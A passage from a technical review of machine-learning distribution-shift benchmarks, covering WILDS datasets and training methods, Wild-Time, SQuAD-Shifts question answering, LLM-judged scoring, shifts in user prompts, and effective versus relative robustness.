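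The figures also depend on which cameras are in the test set. On a separate group of 32 new cameras, which Koh and colleagues used for tuning, macro F1 was 37.4, higher than on the test cameras, but average accuracy was lower, at 62.7%. The two groups contain different species and different shares of empty pictures, and macro F1 covers only the classes that occur in a group.

Some labels are also wrong, because some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, even after the animal has left. This limits scores on both old and new cameras. A system in the field could do better than these baselines by using a separate animal detector or combining predictions for a burst of pictures. Koh and colleagues left both out to keep the experiments simple and controlled.

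### Tissue from another hospital

Pathologists stain tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the colours differ between hospitals. Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small images cut from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for tuning, and the fifth supplies the test data. The correct answer is yes for half of the images in each split, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

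Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch. Its accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals, 84.9% on the tuning hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. Test-hospital accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the training with a similar procedure and found accuracies of 96.6% on the training hospitals, 78.7% on the tuning hospital and 67.3% on the test hospital.

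Two design choices make the 23-point drop larger than a typical change of hospital might cause. The 93.2% accuracy was measured on images cut from the same 30 slides as the training images, so the model had trained on other tissue from those patients. Koh and colleagues also picked the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. When they moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the drop therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar hospital rather than from harder images, and one slide is probably too little to show the full effect.

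### Later years and the worst region

FMoW contains 141,696 satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onward. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five regions. An ordinary model's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Region | Test images from before 2013 | Test images from 2016 onward |
|---|---|---|
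| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |

The failure comes from the combination of region and date. The model did well on older African images and fairly well on newer images from elsewhere, but its accuracy on newer African images was less than half its accuracy on older ones. A test on region alone would have missed this, and the fall in average accuracy, from 59.7% to 53.0%, shows little of it.

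A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania has few images too. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania may resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while Africa may be more distinct and may have changed faster. African images also have a different mix of categories, including more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. But the overall mix changed much less over time, so this difference does not easily explain why the model had done well in Africa before.

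In the mixed-to-test setting, a model trained on older and newer images together reached 48.6% in its worst region, 16.3 points above the ordinary model's 32.3%. With the train-to-train comparison, the gap would have been 26.0 points.

### Identity terms and toxic comments

CivilComments contains 448,000 comments on online articles, which crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. The domains are eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier may learn to treat a mention of some group as a sign of toxicity. In the test set, about 32% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with about 9% of those that mention Christians, and the training set has similar proportions.

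Koh and colleagues split the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups, and score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Without this split, a model could have the same accuracy for two identities even if it wrongly flagged non-toxic comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

After fine-tuning, DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. Much of this gap has little to do with identity. Toxic comments are a minority, and the model missed many of them, including over 40% of those that mention other religions. When Koh and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using identities, its worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%.

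The effect of identity terms is clearer in a closely related model that Koh and colleagues trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians, but 24.0% of those that mention LGBTQ people, 26.6% for White people and 27.8% for Black people. Koh and colleagues could not rule out that less consistent human labels cause some of this difference, because the groups were too small for a separate comparison.

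### The other six datasets

Scores are percentages except for PovertyMap's, which are correlations with the true values.

| Dataset | Task | New in the test data | Score | ID | OOD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells from a microscope image | Experimental batches | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Mixed-to-test |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule | Molecules with other core structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split of all data |
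| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | Countries | Average accuracy per session | 63.3 | 49.6 | Mixed-to-test |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed-to-test |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average accuracy |
| Py150 | Predict the next item in Python code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | Train-to-train |

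The gaps should not be ranked by size, since they differ in both their scores and their references.

### Training methods that use the domains

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimises the average loss over all training examples and ignores which domain each example comes from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use the domain labels.

CORAL adds a penalty when the means and covariances of the features in a network's last layer differ between domains. If images from every hospital produce features with the same statistics, the classifier should depend less on the colour of the stain.

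Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Suppose leafy backgrounds appear with turkeys at one camera and with ocelots at another. A classifier that used the background would need different weights at each camera, so IRM penalises features that encode the background.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, Σ q_train(d) × L(d), where L(d) is the model's loss on domain d and q_train(d) is that domain's share of the training data. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimises the largest L(d) instead, so a small domain with a high loss gets more weight than it would in ordinary training.

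| Dataset | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Apart from CivilComments, the only improvement over ordinary training on any of the ten datasets was CORAL's 1.8-point gain on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments, the settings selected by tuning used the weakest CORAL and IRM penalties tried, which also suggests that the penalties helped little. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM's very low score on iWildCam comes partly from a biased estimate of its penalty when a camera has few images.

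Even on CivilComments, a simple change in sampling achieved most of the gain over ordinary training without the methods' special features. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all sampled equally from four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. Sampling this way without any further method gave 66.2%, about the same as CORAL and IRM. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gave 69.2%. Group DRO reached 70.0%, 14 points above ordinary training, but its lead over balancing was within the variation between runs.

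### Datasets chosen for their drops

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in a standard model's performance. This makes sense for comparing remedies, which can only be tested where there is a drop to reduce. But because the datasets were selected this way, the ten drops are weak evidence of how often a change of hospital, country or user does harm in practice. An appendix describes shifts they considered and rejected.

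One rejected dataset records pedestrian stops by New York police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, which Koh and colleagues oppose as racially discriminatory. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 36.2% of the White pedestrians the model flagged had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. When the model was trained only on stops of Black pedestrians, the figure for them was 13.1%, so the disparity did not come from a mismatch between training and test data. It may come from noisier records for some groups.

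The police data give reason for caution about CivilComments, where the worst group is compared with the average and nobody could train a separate model for each group. The same comparison would have made the police data appear to show a large distribution shift.

Another dataset recorded where two regulatory proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. For the protein MAX, Koh and colleagues used each cell type in turn as the test set. Average precision was 64.9% on familiar cell types and 59.6% on new ones, a difference they did not consider significant. When they tested only on liver, it fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Despite this large drop, they did not present the liver result as a benchmark, because they were wary of relying on one cell type and had trouble training a model that fitted all of them. Camelyon17, by contrast, relies on a single, visually distinctive test hospital.

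Many shifts across product categories and years in Amazon reviews, and across users and years in Yelp reviews, reduced performance only modestly. The appendix also lists new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars as a shift that does not reduce performance.

Choosing whole datasets this way distorts model comparisons less than ImageNet-A's filter does, because it doesn't automatically favor models whose mistakes differ from those of one particular network.

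### Adding unlabelled data

Hospitals and camera traps produce far more images than anyone can label. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. This update, WILDS 2.0, kept the same labelled data and scoring method. Where possible, the experiments trained models on unlabelled examples from the test domains, such as images from the test hospital, but not on the test images themselves or any labels from those domains.

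Some of the methods align features between training and test domains. DANN, for example, trains a network so that a second classifier cannot predict from its features which domain an image comes from. Self-training methods use the model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled images. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" fully, then trains a "student" on altered versions of the images with the teacher's labels, while FixMatch generates new labels at every training step. SwAV pretrains a network on the unlabelled images by training it to assign different views of the same image to the same cluster. The table gives scores on the shifted test sets.

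| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary training with true labels for the extra images | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

On Camelyon17, SwAV came within a point of the 92.3% it scored on the training hospitals. But about half of the total improvement came from augmentation, which needs no extra images and includes random colour changes that imitate differences in staining. On FMoW the best gain was 3 points, and on iWildCam, where the extra images came from cameras other than the test cameras, no method helped. The last row shows that the extra images contain much more useful information than these methods extracted without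 labels.

None of the methods clearly improved on ordinary training for the poverty, wheat, molecule or text datasets. Faulty code is an unlikely reason, because all the methods except CORAL beat ordinary training when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on a standard shift from photographs to sketches. The successful methods rely on altering an image without changing its label. This is hard with text or molecules, and even with images of wheat fields, where cropping can cut off the objects the model has to find.

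### Shifts over time

FMoW is the only WILDS dataset explicitly split by date. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of five datasets and six tasks in which models are trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The scores below are percentages for ordinary training.

| Task | Years covered | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from American school yearbook photographs | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
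| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of a research preprint from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The score for deaths is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The other scores are accuracies. The paper's summary gives an average performance drop of 20%, but the scores in this table fall by an average of about 11.5 points, or 15% of their original values. Wild-Time has the same selection effect as WILDS, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets that showed a substantial drop.

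The shifts were meant to develop gradually, so that a model might learn the trend and extrapolate it. Performance on the satellite and hospital data gets worse with time, but on the yearbook photographs, models did better on pictures from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. A longer interval does not always mean a larger shift, perhaps because fashions in hair and dress come and go.

None of the 13 methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating a model one period at a time, which gives recent data more influence, raised accuracy on preprint titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. A second protocol imitates a regularly updated system by training a model up to each point in time and testing it on the next few periods. Most of the findings were the same.

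### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the WILDS datasets to test pretrained models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP scores poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training and much better after fine-tuning.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) lets a model return several possible labels instead of one. The aim is coverage, which means that the set contains the right label even in a new domain. The two methods designed for this purpose had better coverage in new domains than the alternatives, both with a pretrained ResNet-18 on Camelyon17, FMoW and iWildCam and with BERT features on Amazon reviews. Coverage has to be judged together with the size of the sets, because a model that returns every possible label always includes the right one.

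Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same dataset. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses iWildCam's official splits and macro F1, but its set-up is lighter than the original high-resolution one, so it presents its results as a comparison between related models, not as a challenge to the public rankings. Its method is based on the idea that a useful cue may hold for some cameras and not others, whereas methods such as IRM look for cues that hold for all of them.

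Newer wildlife models may also have been trained on photographs from the cameras that iWildCam treats as new. iWildCam's photographs come from the Wildlife Conservation Society, whose public collection is now a source of training images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) therefore excluded the society's data from its test of camera-trap classifiers and used photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi instead. An automated search found 7,042 possible near-copies of training images among the test images, but closer comparison ruled out all of them.

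## New text sources for question answering: SQuAD-Shifts

Miller and colleagues tried to change only the source of the text in SQuAD-Shifts, whereas most WILDS datasets change several things at once. Models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions scored only slightly lower on news stories but much lower on Reddit posts and product reviews, while people did well on all three.

### One procedure, four sources

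| Set | Source | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | The list of 10,000 articles that SQuAD's builders drew on | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

For the new Wikipedia set, Miller and colleagues left out every article that SQuAD already used. They took the text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later changes in language would not matter. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so they merged some with the next one. For Reddit, they joined each post's title to its body and replaced links with a placeholder. They then sampled passages from each source to match SQuAD's passage lengths in characters.

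For each paragraph, one crowdworker, paid $9.60 an hour, wrote up to five questions and highlighted the answers. The procedure differed from SQuAD's in two details. The platform used to hire SQuAD's workers no longer existed, and workers handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The new Wikipedia set shows whether such details affect the scores.

No procedure can keep the questions constant when the text changes, because people ask different things about a saucepan than about a battle. The shift in SQuAD-Shifts is therefore a change in both the text and the questions people ask about it.

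### Small losses on news, large ones on reviews

Teams that entered SQuAD's public ranking had to upload their models, not just their answers. This let Miller and colleagues run, unchanged, more than 100 models submitted from 2016 onward. Three of the researchers also answered questions from each set. The table shows the average points lost compared with the original SQuAD.

| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
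|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, F1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| People, F1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Models, exact match | 4.6 | 5.8 | 20.0 | 24.8 |
| People, exact match | – | 2.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The models' F1 scores fell about ten times as much on Reddit and Amazon text as on new Wikipedia articles. People's scores fell only slightly more on Reddit and Amazon than on the Wikipedia articles, so the unfamiliar sources seem to have made almost no difference to human performance.

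On exact match, people lost about 9 points on Reddit and Amazon. A likely reason is that in informal writing it is less clear where an answer begins and ends. On either score, the models lost about 11 points more than people did on Reddit, and 14 or 15 more on Amazon. The models' raw exact-match drop of 24.8 points on Amazon therefore overstates their disadvantage relative to people.

The next table gives F1 for some of the models. BiDAF dates from 2016, BERT from 2018 and XLNet from 2019.

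| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

XLNet matched people on the original SQuAD but scored 10 points below them on Amazon reviews. BERT-Large lost 11.9 points on Amazon and 11.5 on Reddit, but only about 2.1 on the New York Times. Weaker models lost more, and on average each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon.

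Miller and colleagues saw no evidence of overfitting on the new Wikipedia set, because the scores followed a straight line instead of levelling off among the best models. Each point gained on SQuAD corresponded to a gain of only 0.92 points on the new set. Recht and colleagues had expected a slope below 1 if researchers had overfitted to a test set, and the best models here did lose more than BiDAF. But people, who cannot have overfitted to the old set, lost 2.7 points on the new one, exactly as much as XLNet. Miller and colleagues did find three models whose builders had trained them on SQuAD's development set, and these scored higher on that set than their test scores would predict.

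SQuAD scores predicted the results on all four new sets better than they predicted resistance to deliberate attack. Miller and colleagues used Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage without changing the correct answer. SQuAD scores accounted for 73% of the variation in F1 between models under the stronger version of the attack, compared with 89% to 99% on the four new sets.

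### XLNet's lost exact matches

The XLNet model with the highest SQuAD score had an unusual problem on the New York Times dataset, where its exact match fell much more than its F1. Exact match fell from 89.9% on SQuAD to 50.9%, while F1 fell by only about 10 points. Exact match also fell to 43.1% on Reddit and 53.9% on Amazon.

If the whole F1 loss came from the 39% of answers that no longer matched exactly, those answers still earned about three-quarters of full F1 credit on average. XLNet was therefore probably finding the right place in the passage but including a few words too many or too few.

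Miller and colleagues suspected that unusual characters in the text caused the drop, but it remained after they standardised the characters and replaced special punctuation with plain equivalents. They report no other cause. The problem does not affect all XLNet models, since XLNet-123 still had an exact match of 86.0% on the New York Times. A user could not have predicted this difference from the two models' scores on SQuAD or their F1 on new Wikipedia articles.

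### Explanations that account for little

Perhaps Reddit posts and reviews simply contain more questions of the kinds that models find hard. Miller and colleagues tested this by sorting questions into categories and calculating the score a model would get if only the mix of categories changed:

predicted F1 = Σ share(c) × F1(c)

Here share(c) is the share of category c in the new set, and F1(c) is the model's score on that category in SQuAD. Suppose a model scores 100 on questions answered by a noun phrase and 75 on questions answered by a place. If each kind makes up half of SQuAD, the model's overall score is 87.5. If place questions make up 70% of the new set, the predicted score is 82.5, so the change in mix explains a 5-point drop.

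"The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models" first compares the datasets by answer type. The New York Times set has more answers that are people's names, and the Amazon set has more that are adjective phrases. On Reddit, differences in answer type predict a loss of 2 to 3 F1 points, but the actual loss is 14.0.

Syntactic divergence measures how much the grammatical structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. It predicted a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit. Passage length, in words or sentences, did not explain the drops either.

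The researchers labelled 192 questions from each set by hand according to the kind of reasoning required. Questions that use different words from the passage, and need outside knowledge to connect the two, made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. This difference seems to explain little of the drop in performance, because the predicted scores were almost the same as on SQuAD. Questions that require combining several sentences were equally common in the New York Times and Amazon samples, at 16.7%, although models did much better on the New York Times.

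The reasoning test is the least precise of these, because 8.3% of 192 is only 16 questions, too few to measure a model's score on that category well. All the tests also assume that questions in one category are equally hard in every source, but a question about a person may be harder to answer from a Reddit post than from an encyclopedia article. The tests can show that the mix of questions is not the main cause of the loss, so most of it must come from such differences within categories.

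Models' scores fell proportionally less on questions to which all the crowdworkers had given the same answer. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in questions with less clear-cut answers, although people could still answer most of these, judging by their F1 scores.

SQuAD-Shifts shows that a model's ability to find answers depends on the kind of writing it was trained on. Models trained on Wikipedia did much better on newspaper articles, which are also edited prose, than on posts and reviews. Nobody has established which feature of the posts and reviews causes the difference. It could be slang, loose punctuation, first-person storytelling or the subject matter. Rewriting reviews in the style of an encyclopedia, with the same facts and questions, would help to separate the effect of style from that of subject.

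### Training on several datasets

An obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. In a 2019 competition, the Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) shared task, teams trained models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested them on twelve others. Those twelve differ in more than their text, so Miller and colleagues also ran five of the MRQA models on SQuAD-Shifts. The table pairs three of them with models from SQuAD's public ranking that had similar SQuAD scores. All figures are exact-match scores.

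| Model | Entered in | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | MRQA | 89.6 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| XLNet-123 | SQuAD ranking | 89.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| BERT, whole-word version | MRQA | 87.1 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| BERT-Large, tuned | SQuAD ranking | 87.5 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT-Large, adversarially trained | MRQA | 80.1 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| DNET | SQuAD ranking | 80.2 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| People | – | 89.4 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

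Delphi scored about 4 points higher than XLNet-123 on the posts and reviews, though the two scored the same on SQuAD. In the other two pairs, the extra datasets made little difference. Delphi's builders also experimented with data augmentation and how often to sample each dataset, so its lead may not come from the extra data alone. All five MRQA models still had much lower F1 scores than people did.

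### Fine-tuning, prompting and robustness

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset. The other 15 were the four SQuAD-Shifts sets and 11 existing datasets, which include English exams from China, medical articles and trivia questions.

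The researchers measured robustness by comparing each model's average F1 on the 15 other datasets with that of fully fine-tuned models that scored the same on SQuAD. Most differences between models had no clear effect, including the type of transformer and, within the BERT and GPT-2 families, model size. Methods that train only a small part of the weights were no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, and neither were two methods designed to improve robustness. Robustness depended mainly on how the researchers had prepared a model for the task.

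| Method | What the model receives | Out-of-distribution F1 at the same SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All of SQuAD's training questions, with a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends | Baseline |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | The same layer, trained on 16 to 1,024 questions | About the same |
| Few-shot prompt fine-tuning | 16 to 1,024 questions, with no new layer; the model learns to write the answer | Higher |
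| In-context learning | One or four solved SQuAD questions in the prompt; no training | Higher |
| Zero-shot | Only the passage and the question | Higher |

The best in-context model was more robust than the best fully fine-tuned model only in the sense that its score dropped less when the data changed. The fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions, and the two had similar scores on the other datasets.

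This smaller loss is not very surprising. A zero-shot model has had no training on SQuAD's questions, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on SQuAD than on another dataset of similar difficulty. Fine-tuning provides that training, and when Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD questions used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but their robustness fell.

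Some details of the experiment make the comparison less fair. In the in-context tests, the researchers cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which must have removed the answer from some longer passages and would lower the in-context scores by different amounts on different datasets. Among the models fine-tuned on a few questions, two GPT models with over a billion parameters were especially robust, but they were also the largest in that group, so their size or their design could be the reason.

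Results on some of the 15 datasets also differed from the average. On the new Wikipedia set, all the models scored about as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, zero-shot and in-context use had an advantage only with GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP, a Wikipedia dataset whose questions often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once their SQuAD scores passed about 70.

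### Memorised answers

These results come from models of 2022 and earlier, and SQuAD-Shifts scores for the latest commercial models are hard to find. They would also be harder to interpret. SQuAD has been public since 2016 and SQuAD-Shifts since 2020, so training data collected from the web may include their questions and answers. That data probably also includes a great many Reddit posts and product reviews, so text from these sources may be no further from it than blurry photographs are from LAION.

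Asking the questions without the passages is one way to check for memorised answers. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this test for four fairly small open language models, all from the OLMo family. They answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of the questions in the original SQuAD correctly, so they had not memorised most of the answers.

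The models scored 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, but this is weak evidence of memorisation. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions whose answers are not in the passage, and the prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable". In a test set where about half the questions are of this kind, a model could score about 50% by always giving that reply.

Even if a model scores low without the passage, having been trained on that passage may make it easier for the model to find the answer there. Larger models may also memorize more than these did.

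### When a correct answer fails to match

Exact match suits a model that copies its answer from the passage, but chatbots often rephrase. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example from a passage about planning routes, where the accepted answers include "a round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that replied "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" would get no credit, although the passage supports every word.

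They tested two commercial models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. A third model, gpt-6-luna, then graded the answers that didn't match the human answers. In one test, it was given only the human answers and judged whether the model's answer meant the same. In the other, it was given only the passage and the question, and judged whether the answer was complete and supported by the text.

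| Score out of 100 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| With credit for the same meaning | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| With credit for support in the passage | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Which model looks better depends on the score used. Gemini leads on exact match, Claude leads on meaning, and the two are level on how well the passage supports their answers.

The highest scores may be too high, because a single model judged the answers and Sekharan and colleagues did not check its judgments independently. The judge also accepted over 90% of the two models' answers to questions labelled unanswerable, so either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was too lenient.

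Fine-tuning can raise exact match for reasons other than better reading. Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model, and its exact match rose from 56.9% to 90.9%, above both commercial models. More than half of this gain came from declining to answer unanswerable questions, and the rest came from more exact matches on answerable ones. Since the judge did not grade this model's answers, it is unclear how much of the improvement on answerable questions came from understanding the passages better and how much from learning which words SQuAD's annotators tend to highlight.

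Strict scoring can also create a false drop under distribution shift. If a chatbot rephrases its answers more often on Reddit posts than on Wikipedia, its exact match will fall even if its answers are just as good. Human results on SQuAD-Shifts suggest this risk is real, since people lost about 9 points of exact match on Reddit but only 2.9 of F1. A fair test of current models would need a score that accepts rephrased answers on both the old and new sets, and some human checking of the grader, whether that is a person or a model.

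### Changes in what users ask

SQuAD-Shifts changes the text but keeps the task the same, whereas people who use a chatbot also change the tasks they give it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied this with a method called LENS. It used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and kept the first message and reply of each English conversation.

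They divided these prompts by time, location and type of user. They defined user types by how early people had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Pairing different training and test groups gave 192 splits. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each of the 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

Each of these models was compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the group used for testing. Both answered the same 100 prompts in each split, and GPT-4o chose the better response or called a tie. As with the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS, harder prompts in some groups do not distort the result.

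| Test prompts from | Splits | Similarity to training prompts | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, compares two collections of text by how a language model represents them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

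Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as an "average loss" of 73%, which means that the models lost 73% of comparisons, not that the quality of their answers fell by 73%. A slightly worse response counts as a loss just as a useless one does, so the figure does not measure how noticeable the difference would be to a user.

The measured similarity does not explain the differences between the rows. Prompts from another type of user were more similar to the training prompts than prompts from a later period were, yet the models lost about twice as often on them. The design of the splits may be the reason. For the time splits, the oracle's training data covered all months up to the test month, including the earlier months used to train the other model, so the two models' training was much more similar than in the other splits. Within the time splits, losses did tend to increase as the gap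 between training and testing grew.

Win rates of 1% or 2% are surprisingly low for two models that differ only in whose prompts they were trained on. Better training replies in some groups can't fully explain this, because each group was used for training in some splits and testing in others. Repeated prompts may also contribute. Seegmiller and Preum removed any overlap between the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts, but they noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle could have trained on nearly the same request, together with a reply from one of OpenAI's models. Language may matter for the location splits, since one of their Paris examples is in French although they had meant to keep only English prompts.

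## Separating robustness from accuracy: the fitted line

Suppose model A scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points to the shift and model A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy on a shifted set mixes a model's general ability with its resistance to the shift.

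Comparing how much accuracy models lose under a shift doesn't fully separate robustness from accuracy, because more accurate models usually lose less. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet loses 12.5 points and a model with 80% loses 11.4, although neither does better on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

### Effective and relative robustness

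Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with what is normal for its accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve β to a collection of standard models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model that scores x on the ordinary set. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and expected scores:

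ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The fitted line for ImageNetV2 is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, where x is a model's ImageNet accuracy and β(x) is its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy, both in percent. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet should score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so if it scores 72%, its effective robustness is about 3.4 points. If models A and B had got their scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, A would be 6.4 points above the line and B 3.7 points below it.

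A high ρ is not enough to make a training method worth using, because the method may lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. If f is the original model and f′ the same model after the new training method, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose that the model with 80% and 72% is a modified version of one that scored 84% and 73%. The original was on the line, since 84% predicts 73.0%. The modification raised effective robustness from 0 to 3.4 points, but relative robustness is −1 point, and the original is the better choice for accuracy. If a modification instead gives positive relative robustness and zero effective robustness, the model has improved in general but is no more robust than other models of its new accuracy.

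Effective and relative robustness can give conflicting results in practice, as they do for adversarial training. Some of Taori and colleagues' tests use short stretches of video and count a model as correct only if it classifies every one of several neighbouring frames correctly. On one of these sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on this test than ordinary ResNet-50s.

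### What 204 models had in common

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They fitted the lines to 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and used no method aimed at robustness. Most of the others either used such a method or were trained on much more data.

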